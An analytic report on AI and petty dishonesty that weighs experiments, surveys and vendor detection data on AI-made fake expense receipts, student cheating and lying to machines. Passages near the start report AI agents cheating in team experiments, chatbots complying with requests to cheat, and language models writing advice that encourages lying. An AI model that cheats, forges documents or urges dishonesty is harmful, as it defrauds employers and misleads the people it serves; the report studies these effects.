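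A newer experiment suggests that how readily AI cheats depends on which model people use. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested seven models as agents working in teams, and varied whether a fellow agent cheated, behaved honestly or stayed silent. With a silent peer, none of the agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated, while all of those based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash did. The other three models cheated in about 80% of cases. The experiment varied a peer's behaviour rather than a user's request, so it doesn't replicate the 2025 finding of 98% compliance. But the differences between models are too large to apply that figure to AI in general, and safety tests are needed to measure how current models respond to requests for fakes.

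Refusals by some models may also prevent less cheating than they seem to, because users can switch to a model that complies. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, participants chose an agent after seeing the agents' past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

The findings about people should stay accurate longer than those about models. The program in the first two studies wasn't a language model, so those studies' results don't depend on what GPT-4 could do. But habits may have changed since the experiments, and people who use a chatbot every day may feel differently about giving it a dishonest task.

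### Which condition a fake receipt resembles

Asking a chatbot for a fake receipt is an explicit request, so it resembles the plain-language condition much more than the dial condition. The user can hardly deny knowing what the chatbot would produce. The relevant figure is therefore closer to the quarter of instructions that asked for cheating than to the 85% of people who moved the dial away from accuracy.

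Other requests are vaguer. A shopper might ask a chatbot to make a complaint as convincing as possible, or an employee might tell an AI agent to claim whatever it can from a business trip. If the AI invents a detail, the user gets a lie they didn't ask for. The dial result could matter more as agents take over such paperwork, if they do invent things when told to maximise a payout. But people may not be eager to delegate it. After trying both approaches, 74% of participants in the third and fourth studies said they would rather do such a task themselves, including most of those who had cheated.

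Chatbots comply with dishonest requests more often than people do, but this creates uplift mainly for deceptions that used to require another person's help, such as handing in an essay that somebody else wrote. Someone who fakes a receipt with a chatbot would seldom have asked a colleague to do it instead. They would probably have used a template, with no one involved who could refuse.

For forged receipts, a better comparison is between people who report for themselves and people who give a machine explicit rules. Cheating rose from about 5% in the first group to 25% in the second. Both groups had the means to cheat and neither needed any skill, so the difference reflects how people felt about cheating or how they used the method, rather than how much time it saved. An image generator also saves a forger hours, so the experiments leave out a large part of what AI might add.

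### Dishonest advice from AI

AI could also make cheating feel less wrong by telling people that it is fine. For *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) paid 395 people to write advice that encouraged either honesty or lying. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on these texts, then gave other people either its advice or the human-written advice before a die-roll game. In the main experiment, 1,572 participants played in pairs. They earned money only if both players reported the same number, and higher numbers earned more. First players reported an average of 4.22 without advice, 4.22 after AI advice to be honest, and 4.99 after AI advice to lie.

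In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues, the same team, repeated the experiment with a later model, GPT-J, and 1,817 people who each rolled alone. The average reported roll was 3.98 without advice and 4.59 after dishonest AI advice. The share who claimed a six rose from 21% to 32%, while honest reporting would give about 17%. Honest advice again made no difference. Participants who knew where their advice came from rated lying as more justifiable after dishonest advice than after honest advice (41 versus 28 on a 100-point scale).

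In both experiments, advice from AI worked about as well as advice from a person, even when participants were told that a machine had written it. This makes the uplift hard to measure. A chatbot adds nothing if a friend would have given the same encouragement, but it is also available to people who have no such friend or wouldn't dare to ask. The models in these experiments also imitated writers who earned a bonus when somebody lied, so the experiments measured how dishonest advice affects people who read it, not how often an ordinary chatbot gives it. The findings are also less relevant to an employee who asks for a fake receipt, because that person has usually already decided to cheat.

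### Lying to a machine

AI may also affect cheating when it replaces the person a customer would have to lie to, as when a company lets a chatbot handle refunds. Maréchal and colleagues studied this kind of change in two experiments with 848 participants, recruited from a pool at two universities in Zurich. In the first, participants tossed a coin ten times at home and earned two Swiss francs, about $2, for each winning toss they reported. Some reported to an experimenter on a Skype call and others filled in an online form.

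People who reported their tosses to a person in a call claimed about 54% wins, and those who used the form claimed about 62%. Since half the tosses should win, people misreported roughly 7.6% of their losing tosses as wins in a call and 23.4% on the form, about three times as many. Contact with a person seems to matter more than speaking aloud, since people who typed their results to the experimenter in a chat claimed 55.9% wins, while those who spoke to an automated system with the experimenter's recorded voice claimed 60.1%. A University of Michigan School of Information summary, *Cohn* (2022), gives a smaller ratio, with 9% cheating when they reported to a person and 22% when they reported to a bot, perhaps because it combines these conditions.

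In the second experiment, participants could choose between a call and the form. They split almost evenly, but people were about four percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win they had claimed in an earlier round. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that companies could aim their checks at customers who avoid staff. But since about half of all participants chose the form, avoiding staff would be weak evidence against any one customer.

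These experiments, from 2013 and 2014, used a form and a recorded voice rather than AI. A modern chatbot that converses like a person might restore some of the discomfort. The recorded voice didn't, but *Honesty in the Digital Age* also cites a study in which a humanlike robot that watched participants reduced cheating about as much as a human observer. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites further cases of people cheating less in front of a robot or a digital avatar. The findings give a company reason to expect more false claims when AI replaces a member of staff, but little reason to expect a change when it replaces an online form, which many people already use to file expenses and refund requests.

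### From the game to an expense claim

The sums in these experiments are small, at most 60 cents in the die-roll studies by Köbis and colleagues, while an AI-made receipt is for about $100. This matters less than it seems, because average reports in the studies that Abeler and colleagues collected hardly changed as the possible gain rose from a few cents to $50. But *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of 123 results from games in which people cheat together, found more cheating when the stakes were high.

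Most die-roll games also lack an obvious victim, because the money comes from a research budget. Large employers and online shops may seem just as faceless to the people who cheat them. Abeler and colleagues found much the same behaviour in almost a dozen studies where the money came from another participant, but *Collaborative Dishonesty* found more cheating when no third party suffered. In the tax study, the victim was a sympathetic one, the Red Cross, and participants still wanted to hide 15% to 17% of their income. Customers may be less likely to cheat a small trader who knows them, but none of these experiments tests that.

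A bigger difference is that cheaters in these games aren't punished, whereas an employee caught with a fake receipt may lose their job. This should make cheating more common in the laboratory than at work. Gerlach and colleagues found less dishonesty in field studies than in laboratory studies, even though they included only anonymous experiments without sanctions. Using a chatbot may also increase the risk of punishment, because it can leave a written record of the request.

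An experimenter who offers a dial marked "maximize profit" also implies that people are allowed to use it. In the plain-language study, participants watched short videos of an agent reporting honestly, cheating a little and cheating fully, which users of expense software wouldn't see. The implied permission could exaggerate both the overall level of cheating and the effect of the machine, since only the dial group had an official-looking control for profit. Changing the labels on the dial didn't alter the result, but the new labels still offered profit as a legitimate goal. However, implied permission can't explain all cheating. In *Collective Punishment and Cheating in the Die-Under-the-Cup Task*, participants' reports averaged more than the 3.5 expected from honest reporting, even though the researchers had asked them not to cheat.

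All participants in these studies also learn that they have an opportunity to cheat and how to use the AI. Outside the laboratory, people first have to think of cheating this way or hear about it, so an effect that is large among people who know the method may be small in the whole population.

The Cifas survey provides a rough check on the fivefold rise in cheating in the die-roll game with explicit rules. The same increase would have taken admitted first-party fraud from 8% of British adults in 2021 to 40% by 2025, but the share did not rise. This rules out using the ratio from Köbis and colleagues as a multiplier for petty fraud as a whole, but it doesn't contradict their result, since most frauds in the survey need no AI.

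## Surveys that ask people about their own misuse

Experiments don't show how many people cheat in ordinary life, but researchers can ask people in surveys. Two companies that sell expense software did so in the spring of 2026, and both reported a figure of 40% for receipts made with AI.

### Two surveys of fake receipts

Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI* (2026) and Perk's *1 in 5 employees regularly misrepresent expenses* (2026) asked different groups about different things. The British figure in the first column comes from Emburse's companion article, *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026).

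| | Emburse | Perk |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 5–8 May 2026 | 15–28 April 2026 |
| Sample | 1,000 people in the US, 1,000 in the UK | 8,000 people in the US, UK, Germany, France and Spain |
| Who qualified | Adults in professional employment | Staff of companies with 250 or more employees who travel for work at least twice a year and file expenses |
| What they admitted | Using AI to generate a fake receipt | Submitting an AI-generated receipt |
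| At least once | 40% in the US, 29% in the UK | 40% |
| Regularly | No figure | 8% |

Emburse's 40% includes the 6% of Americans who used AI to replace a lost receipt for a real purchase, which costs the employer nothing. The other 34% used AI either to invent a purchase or to raise the price of a real one. Emburse says in its press release that 19% invented a purchase, but in its article it says 19% raised the price of one, so it is unclear which was more common. Perk doesn't separate lost receipts from invented ones, so part of its 40% may also be harmless.

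Everyone in Perk's sample files expenses, so its figure is close to a participation rate. Emburse's sample may include people who have never filed a claim, which should lower its figure.

For estimating losses, the 8% who regularly submit AI-made receipts matter more than the 40% who have done it at least once. The regular share was 10% in Germany, 8% in the US and Spain, 7% in France and 5% in the UK. Perk doesn't define "regularly", but it may mean only a few times a year. One in five employees regularly misrepresented expenses by some method, and those in the US put the value of their false claims at about $330 a year on average, which is three or four claims at roughly $100 a receipt.

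Both sponsors profit if employers worry about fake receipts, and Emburse's article recommends an Emburse product for checking them. That interest can affect which questions a company asks and which answers it publishes. Neither company gives the exact wording of its question about AI receipts. Neither reports what people would have done without AI, so even an accurate 40% would measure participation, not uplift. The 40% also differs in kind from AppZen's 71%, which is a share of detected fakes.

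Emburse's comparison with its own 2024 survey shows a much smaller change. The share of American employees who had passed off personal purchases as business expenses rose three points, to 27%. With about 1,000 people in each survey, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. The samples also differed, because only the 2024 survey was limited to full-time employees and to people under 65.

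The 27% also makes the figure for AI receipts look odd. Charging an employer for your own shopping needs no forgery, yet it appears to be less common than faking receipts with AI, which became easy only in 2025. But the question about shopping specified financial circumstances as the reason, so it may have missed people with other reasons.

In 2025, 8% of British adults told Cifas that they had committed first-party fraud of any kind, while Emburse's figure for British workers is 29% for AI receipts alone. Professional workers have more chances to fake an expense than adults in general, but the gap is so wide that at least one of the surveys is probably very inaccurate. Cifas's figure would be too low if people hid what they had done, and Emburse's would be too high if people ticked boxes without reading the question.

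### Careless answers

Careless answers are a particular problem in opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take online surveys for small rewards. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, measured how common they are. In November 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, put four trap questions to 11,114 adults from such a source. The true answer to each was almost certainly no:

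- 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up.
- 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920.
- 10% said they had visited the International Space Station.
- 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, a class of only two ships.

Altogether, 18% said yes to at least one. Many of these people seem to say yes to almost anything. In the whole sample, 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions, many of them about uncommon things. When Pew ran a similar test in 2023 on panels recruited by random sampling, the share was between 1% and 2%.

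People who always say yes distort estimates of rare behaviours far more than estimates of common ones. Suppose they make up 10% of a sample and everyone else answers honestly. If 50% of the honest respondents have done something, the survey will show 55%. If only 2% have done it, the survey will show 11.8%, almost six times the rate among honest respondents. According to the Pew Research Center, people who always say yes led some opt-in surveys to overstate the number of Americans who swallowed bleach to protect themselves from COVID-19.

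One of Emburse's results looks like an error of this sort. In its survey, 9% of respondents said they had "built their own AI tools" to generate fake receipts, which would be roughly a quarter of everyone who had made one. Few people would need to, since an ordinary chatbot can draw the receipt. The figure is about as high as the share of Pew's respondents who said they had been to space. Some respondents may have been telling the truth, because AI can now write a small program for someone who can't code, and others may have counted a saved prompt as a tool. But we can't have much confidence in an estimate of 8% from a survey that produces 9% for something this unlikely.

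Careless answers at the rate in Pew's test would not account for the whole 40%. If 18% of Emburse's American sample said yes without reading, and all of them fell into the 40%, then 22 of the remaining 82 people in every hundred, or about 27%, would have made a fake receipt. The true correction could be larger, because Mercer could not tell how many careless respondents the traps missed, or smaller, because the polling companies that Emburse and Perk hired may screen people better than Pew's supplier did. Neither sponsor describes any screening. Emburse's stated margin of error of three points allows only for chance in a random sample, not for careless answers.

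### Hiding and not replying

Surveys can miss people who misused AI, because they can deny it or not reply. Delphino (2025), in *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses*, surveyed a class of about 120 computer science students anonymously and got 49 usable replies. Fourteen students, or 28%, admitted using AI to write code when the professor didn't allow it. If none of the other 71 students had done so, the share for the whole class would be 12%, and if all of them had, it would be 71%. Only one student agreed to be interviewed.

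False denials are easier to reduce, because a survey can be designed so that nobody learns an individual's answer. In a list experiment, researchers divide people at random into two groups. One group sees a few harmless statements, such as "I wear glasses for reading", and reports only how many are true. The other group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I have claimed expenses with a receipt made by AI". The estimate is then:

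prevalence = mean count with the sensitive item − mean count without it

If the averages are 1.68 and 1.60, about 8% of people have done it, though nobody can tell which ones.

This privacy makes the estimate much less precise, because people differ in how many of the harmless statements apply to them. With 1,000 people in each group and counts that have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or 0.045, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±9 percentage points. An estimate of 8% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0% to 17%. Asking the same 2,000 people directly would give a margin of about ±1 point. The list experiment would need about 19,000 people in each group to reduce its margin to ±2 points.

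A direct question can give a precise but wrong answer. If 8% of people have faked a receipt and half of them deny it, a direct survey of 2,000 people will give an estimate of about 4%. A list experiment will be right on average, but a single one this size may not distinguish 8% from zero.

The method also depends on people counting honestly and on the sensitive statement not changing how they answer the others. Someone to whom every statement applies would reveal this by reporting the maximum, so researchers try to choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person. Careless answers can also inflate the estimate. People who pick a number at random will average 2 when the list has four statements and 2.5 when it has five. If 10% of respondents do this, the estimate rises by about five percentage points, even when nobody has done anything wrong.

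Two list experiments with students suggest many don't admit to cheating when asked directly. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, surveyed 1,386 undergraduates at a Vietnamese university in May 2023. Asked directly, 9.6% said they had cheated with ChatGPT, while the list experiment produced an estimate of 23.7%. These students had good reason to be careful, because their own schools had sent out the survey and could expel repeat offenders.

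Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, found nearly the same gap among British undergraduates in August 2024. When asked directly, 8.9% admitted to AI cheating, while the estimate from the list experiment was 21.9%. Newton removed respondents who failed two attention checks, one of which asked them which of five invented AI tools they had used. But each group had a little over 600 people, so the 95% interval for the list estimate is about 9% to 35%, and the gap between the two results is only about twice its standard error.

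Shame may not explain all of that gap either. The direct question let students answer that they had used AI but didn't know whether it was cheating, and 9.4% chose this. The list experiment had no such option, so unsure students had to count the statement as true or false. If most of them counted it as true, the two methods would give nearly the same estimate.

An older technique, randomised response, hides individual answers in another way. *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) traces the logic of list experiments back to this technique, which it credits to Warner (1965). Each respondent privately spins a pointer that selects either "I have done this" or "I have not done this", and then says only whether the selected statement is true. If the pointer selects the first statement 70% of the time and 8% of people have done it, the share who answer "true" will be 0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 92%, or 33.2%.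 Researchers can work backwards from 33.2% to 8%. With 2,000 people the margin of error is about ±5 points, which is narrower than in the list experiment above, but people have to follow an unfamiliar procedure and trust it. People who have done it but say "false" whatever the pointer shows will distort the estimate.

### AI help in paid online studies

Researchers can seldom check what people say about their own misuse against what they did. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for participants on Prolific, a website that pays people small sums to take part in research.

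A survey in July 2026 covered 2,500 people who work on Prolific, most of them in the UK and the rest in the US and Canada. Of these, 504 answered a direct question about whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study. The other 1,996 took part in a double list experiment. Each person saw two lists of three harmless statements, with the sensitive statement added to only one of them. Those who saw it on one list served as the comparison group for the other list. Averaging the two results made the estimate more precise.

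Direct questioning gave 11.3% (95% interval 8.7% to 14.3%), and the double list gave 14.2% (9.7% to 18.7%). The three-point difference is not statistically significant, so there was no clear sign that people were hiding anything, but the intervals are wide enough that moderate concealment is possible. The question may also have been less embarrassing than Newton's, because it didn't mention cheating and asked about AI use that a study allowed.

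The second part of the research used records instead of survey answers. Sehgal and colleagues had the ChatGPT histories of several hundred Prolific workers from an earlier study, all of whom used the chatbot at least once a week. Of these workers, 408 also supplied usable records of their work on the site, which covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers had messaged ChatGPT during 12,564 of those submissions. For each of these, the researchers used a language model to judge whether the chatbot had supplied or materially contributed to an answer. A human coder checked 100 of them and agreed with the model on 88.

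| What Sehgal and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Workers who admitted AI help when asked directly | 11.3% |
| Workers with AI help, by double list | 14.2% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users with AI help at least once | 68.4% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users with AI help on at least 2% of their submissions | 13.5% |
| Submissions with AI help | 1.0% |

The 68.4% comes from regular ChatGPT users and the survey figures come from workers in general, but that explains only part of the difference. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If 68.4% of that group had used it on a study, they would make up 43% of all the workers surveyed, three times the double-list estimate. Shame is unlikely to explain the rest, since hiding people's answers barely raised the share who admitted it.

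Forgetting is more plausible, because the 408 workers had completed an average of about 1,750 submissions each, and few people would remember asking a chatbot about one of them two years earlier. Workers may also not count a single question as help. The records could also overcount, since one wrongly labelled exchange in three years would put a person among the 68.4%. A list experiment doesn't correct for any of these problems.

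The top 5% of workers, 21 people, made 64.1% of the AI-assisted submissions. Without them, the share of submissions with AI help would fall from 1.0% to 0.4%. Banknote forgers showed a similar pattern. Because so few people account for most of the use, neither the 11% nor the 68% is a good guide to how much research data AI affects, and a survey about receipts would need to ask how many fakes each person has made.

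Researchers almost always paid the workers, approving 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. For 60 submissions with a recorded payment decision, the chat showed that the study had banned AI, and researchers paid for all 60. In the formula for harm, the success rate was therefore close to 100%. But Sehgal and colleagues usually couldn't see a study's rules, so they don't know how many of the 7,100 assisted submissions broke any. A researcher may also pay for an answer and later leave it out of the analysis.

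AI help did not become more common over the three years, which is reassuring. But this doesn't measure uplift, because the records begin just after ChatGPT's release and contain no period without it. They also leave out other chatbots, which three quarters of the 408 workers used more than once a month. On the other hand, the 1% is probably too high for Prolific as a whole, because the sample was limited to weekly ChatGPT users.

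### What people count as cheating

Another problem with surveys about AI is that people disagree on which uses are dishonest. One dyslexic student in Newton's survey had AI turn research notes into a first draft, then rewrote it, and called this cheating. Another had ChatGPT write an essay plan and said this wasn't cheating.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the method. In May 2026, *Science* published a survey of more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 American public universities, which used an indirect method to protect their answers. At least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it, according to Maya Kapoor's interview with Igor Chirikov, who led the research. But Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (2026) points out that the question was about submitting AI-generated content as one's own. A biology student who got the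 answers to a multiple-choice test from a chatbot could truthfully say no, which may partly explain why only 5% of biology students said yes.

In the same survey, 26% of daily AI users had used it to cheat, compared with 7% of monthly users. Chirikov told Kapoor that he doesn't know whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more, so the difference is not clear evidence that access to AI increases cheating. The data is from spring 2024, and he said it already felt dated.

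Opinions about what is dishonest can also change between surveys. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit*, reports on a poll of 2,037 American workers for the software company WalkMe. The share who admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. WalkMe attributes the drop to workers becoming more comfortable with AI. If so, many of them may be doing the same thing as before but no longer see it as passing off AI work as their own.

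Questions about specific acts avoid some of this confusion. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) covers a survey that asked more than 6,000 students at British universities about using AI when they knew it wasn't allowed. Among habitual users, 5.2% said they did so most of the time or always. This figure measures persistent cheating, so it can't be compared with the share who have cheated once.

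### Coursework before and after ChatGPT

Unlike the surveys about receipts, surveys about coursework were already asking similar questions before AI. *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024), by Lee, Pope and colleagues, compared anonymous surveys from three American high schools before and after ChatGPT's release. Students reported about as much cheating afterwards as before.

The surveys ask about particular acts in the past month and never use the word "cheating". In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Education, Pope said that students were surprisingly honest in the surveys and, if anything, under-reported what they had done. Constant under-reporting would make the measured level of cheating too low but would not distort the trend. The trend would be misleading only if students' willingness to admit to these acts had changed since ChatGPT appeared.

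Lee, Pope and Miles give figures from a larger group of schools in the education magazine Kappan. In 2019, between 21% and 30.1% of students, depending on the type of school, said they had paraphrased or copied a few sentences without naming the source. In 2023, the range was 24.8% to 31.2%, a difference the researchers regard as noise. The question could miss some AI use, because a student may not think of a chatbot's text as copied from a source. In answer to a separate question in the 2023–24 and 2024–25 school years, about one student in ten said they had used AI to write a whole paper. Lee, Pope and Miles argue that a similar share handed in other people's papers before AI.

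Later surveys have found little change in cheating. In *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues surveyed 4,354 students at six high schools a year and a half after ChatGPT's release and concluded that AI had not changed the pattern of cheating.

Students' impressions of each other are much worse. In a Pew survey reported in *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* (Small, 2026), nearly 60% of teenagers said that students at their school used chatbots to cheat somewhat or very often. Both results can be true, because a few well-known cheats are enough to give everyone at a school this impression. For the same reason, Perk's finding that 72% of employees said they knew a colleague who had misrepresented expenses is weak evidence of how many employees do it.

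The most direct sign of substitution is in *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026), by Challenge Success, the nonprofit that runs the school surveys. The paper compares 13,524 students in early 2024 with 22,460 in the following school year and 6,499 in autumn 2025. Most kinds of cheating stayed level. Unauthorised use of AI rose slightly, while students became less likely to work together when told to work alone. Copying someone else's homework also became less common, but by a smaller amount. Some students now seem to ask a chatbot instead of a friend.

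The surveys can't confirm this, because they compare averages for different groups of students rather than following the same students over time. The first of the three also took place more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so any early jump in AI use would already be in the starting figures.

A stable share of students who cheat could also hide some uplift. Kappan cites research from before ChatGPT in which upwards of 80% of high school students had cheated in some way. AI can raise a share that high only a little, so its effect would show up in how often students cheat or how much of the work they skip. A student who used to copy three answers from a friend and now has a chatbot do the whole assignment is still counted as one student who cheats.

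These findings are the best evidence that AI can become common in a form of petty cheating without greatly increasing the number of people who do it. They may not apply to faked receipts. Copying a friend's homework takes a few minutes, so on Becker's account a chatbot saves a student little effort and should lead few new people to cheat. It saves more effort for an employee who would otherwise have to find a receipt template or learn to edit a photo.

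## Records of the firms that receive false claims

Companies that check expense claims and refund requests see what people send in, including fakes that people might forget or hide when they answer a survey. But these companies can count only the fakes they notice, and most of the published figures come from businesses that sell the checking software.

### AppZen's count of fake receipts

AppZen, which sells expense-auditing software to large employers, has released the most detailed numbers. In March 2025, when OpenAI launched its image generator, none of the fake receipts that AppZen caught were AI-generated. The AI-generated share reached about 14% by September 2025, according to Fox Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts*, and 70.8% by mid-May 2026.

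AppZen caught 1,471 AI-made receipts, worth $148,143 in total, from 745 employees at 174 companies. That averages about $101 per receipt, two receipts per employee and $850 per company. TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts* dates the count from March 2025 to May 2026, while *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Drive Most Expense Fraud* (Thrift, 2026), a guide on a bookkeeping company's website, gives the period as 12 months. Either way, AppZen caught about 100 to 125 AI-made receipts a month.

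Individual cases varied widely around the averages. Thrift puts the median fake at $32, about the price of a meal, but a telecoms employee in Australia claimed $12,900 with 11 fakes, almost 9% of the total value. Nearly a quarter of the fakes came from one of the ten largest American companies, where 142 employees in 22 countries submitted 340 of them. Treasury News Network reports that 41% of offenders at a company of this rank, probably the same one, were repeat offenders. At a European optical retailer, one employee got 45 fakes onto 15 expense reports before anyone noticed a pattern.

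AppZen's chief technology officer, Kunal Verma, says that fake receipts are still "an extremely small percentage of all receipts submitted by employees". There is little reason to doubt this, since AppZen would gain more from saying the opposite. The $148,143 does not measure what employers lost. An employer who catches a fake before paying loses only the time spent dealing with it, and most of the money employers do pay out on fakes goes to ones missing from the count.

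### Why AI's share of the fakes can mislead

AI's share of fake receipts could have risen to 70.8% only because people who would have faked receipts anyway switched to AI. Ruling this out requires knowing how the total number of fakes changed, and AppZen has released only one figure on that. The Star reported in September 2025 that the number of fake receipts AppZen catches had grown by about 30% since May 2024.

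The same article puts AI's share at about 30%, more than twice the 14% that Fox Business gives for that month. The 14% is for fraudulent documents and the 30% is for fraudulent receipts, which may explain the difference, but it matters a good deal which is right. The table sets the number of fakes caught in May 2024 at 100 and relies on AppZen's statement that none of the fakes in 2024 were AI-made.

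| Fakes caught | May 2024 | September 2025, if AI's share was 14% | September 2025, if AI's share was 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made with AI | 0 | 18 | 39 |
| Made by other methods | 100 | 112 | 91 |
| Total | 100 | 130 | 130 |

If AI's share was 14%, other fakes also increased, and there is no sign that AI replaced any of them. If it was 30%, other fakes fell by nine, so nine of the 39 AI-made fakes may have replaced fakes made in other ways, and the remaining 30 may be additional. Both conclusions are uncertain because AppZen may have checked more receipts in 2025 than in 2024. If it checked 30% more, fakes were no more common than before.

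Better detection of AI-made fakes can also raise AI's share of the fakes a firm catches. AppZen started work on a tool for chatbot-made receipts only after the image generator came out, and AppZen's *AI-generated fake receipts* describes its new methods as "still evolving and improving". Suppose employees submit 100 fakes every month, half made with AI and half from templates. AppZen always catches 60% of the template fakes, but it goes from catching 10% of the AI-made ones to catching 80%. At first it catches 30 template fakes and five AI-made ones, so AI's share is 14%. Later it catches 30 and 40, so the share is 57%, although employees' behavior hasn't changed.

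A new detector can greatly increase the number of false claims a firm catches. SAP Concur, a major seller of expense software, says in *Fake Receipts 2.0* that its current checker's detection rate is about 18 times that of earlier checks, which looked only for the output of known receipt websites. Its monthly catches would therefore jump at the switch even if fraud stayed constant. SAPinsider reports that SAP Concur is extending the checker to another of its auditing products in 2026, so its count may well rise again for reasons unrelated to employees' behaviour.

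To turn AI's share of the fakes AppZen caught into a trend in fraud, we would need to know how many receipts it checked each month, how many fakes of every kind it found, and how its detection rate changed for each kind. Of these, we can calculate only a minimum number of fakes from the published figures. If AI's share never exceeded 70.8%, AppZen must have caught at least 607 other fakes along with the 1,471 AI-made ones. The true number of other fakes is probably much higher, because AI's share was far lower for much of the period.

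There were enough template fakes for AI to replace. AppZen said in a webinar announcement that people made more than 3.5 million fake receipts on the four leading receipt websites in six months. Many may never have reached an employer, but if one in a thousand went to an AppZen customer, that would be 3,500, more than twice the number of AI-made fakes that AppZen caught in about a year.

People in the industry disagree about whether the total amount of expense fraud is rising. Mason Wilder, of the fraud examiners' association, says in The Star that members and other experts have told him AI is directly increasing the volume. Chris Juneau, head of product marketing at SAP Concur, says that AI "isn't increasing the frequency of expense fraud" and is only changing how people commit it. Juneau's view deserves some weight because his company sells fraud protection and would benefit from saying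 that fraud is rising. But he gives no totals over time to support it, and Wilder's evidence is second-hand.

### Correcting for missed fakes and false alarms

SAP Concur also gives a figure for all the receipts its checker reviews, which is closer to prevalence than a share of fakes. It flags about 1% of them as potentially AI-generated. Some of these will be honest receipts, and the checker will also miss some fakes, so the flagged rate depends on both kinds of error:

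flagged rate = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate

Solving this for prevalence gives a correction that the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a checker flags 1% of all receipts, and it catches 60% of AI-made receipts but wrongly flags 0.5% of honest ones. The estimated prevalence of AI-made receipts is then (1% − 0.5%) ÷ (60% − 0.5%), or 0.84%. Out of 10,000 receipts, 84 are fakes. The checker catches 50 of them and also flags 50 honest receipts, so half of the employees whose receipts it flags have done nothing wrong. If the false alarm rate is 1% instead, the estimate falls to zero, because false alarms would account for every flag.

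SAP Concur gives neither error rate with its 1%. The table shows how the estimate changes with different assumptions.

| | No false alarms | False alarm rate 0.5% | False alarm rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate 90% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Detection rate 60% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Detection rate 30% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0% |

When fakes are this rare, a change of half a percentage point in the false alarm rate matters about as much as halving the detection rate. SAP Concur employs human auditors to keep false alarms low, but it is unclear how much they can help with AI-made images. Juneau told PYMNTS that the company advises its customers, "Do not trust your eyes". An auditor could still clear an honest receipt by matching it to a card payment, if there is one.

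The expense app Expensify detects AI-made receipts at a far lower rate, finding hundreds a month among the millions it processes, according to The Star. If that means 500 out of 5 million, the rate is 0.01%, a hundredth of SAP Concur's. The two companies have different customers, but it would be surprising if one group cheated a hundred times as often as the other. Expensify may report only the cases it is sure of, or may miss most fakes. Or nearly all of SAP Concur's flags may be false alarms, since a false alarm rate just under 1% would explain the gap.

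Either company could measure how often its checker is wrong. Any receipt from 2019 that the checker flags as AI-made must be a false alarm, because the image generators that make convincing receipts didn't exist then. To measure the detection rate, the company could add its own AI-made receipts to the real claims and count how many the checker catches. It would need to repeat this test with each new image model. It would also need to copy what employees do to avoid detection, such as taking a screenshot of the fake, which removes the hidden data that identifies the image as a chatbot's work.

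### Why surveys find so many more fakes

In the surveys by Emburse and Perk, between 29% and 40% of workers admitted to making or submitting a fake receipt with AI. The 745 employees AppZen caught seem few by comparison, although AppZen doesn't say how many people work for its customers. If the very large company with 142 offenders has 20,000 employees who file expenses, a modest guess for its size, AppZen caught 0.7% of them. If the survey rates also hold at this company, roughly 6,000 to 8,000 of those employees made or submitted fakes, and AppZen caught only about one in fifty.

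Timing explains almost none of the gap. A survey that asks whether people have ever done something would normally find more cases than a year of records, but here the two periods are nearly the same length. Receipts became easy to fake with a chatbot in March 2025, Emburse's survey took place in May 2026, and AppZen's count ends in the same month.

The two groups of workers do differ. Employees may cheat less when they know that software checks their receipts, and company cards make it harder to invent a purchase. Smaller employers often lack such controls, and Emburse's sample was open to their staff. But Perk surveyed people who travel for companies with at least 250 employees, which should be fairly similar to AppZen's customers, and still got 40%. The 174 companies also seem to exclude customers where AppZen found no AI-made fakes, so the share of offenders among all its customers' employees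 is probably even lower.

The difference between making a fake and submitting it may matter more. Isabelle Duarté, marketing chief of the payment card company Soldo, made a receipt out of curiosity and posted it on LinkedIn, according to TechFinitive. Someone who did the same could truthfully tell Emburse that they had used AI to generate a fake receipt, but AppZen would never see the receipt. This difference can't explain Perk's figure, though, which is for receipts that people submitted.

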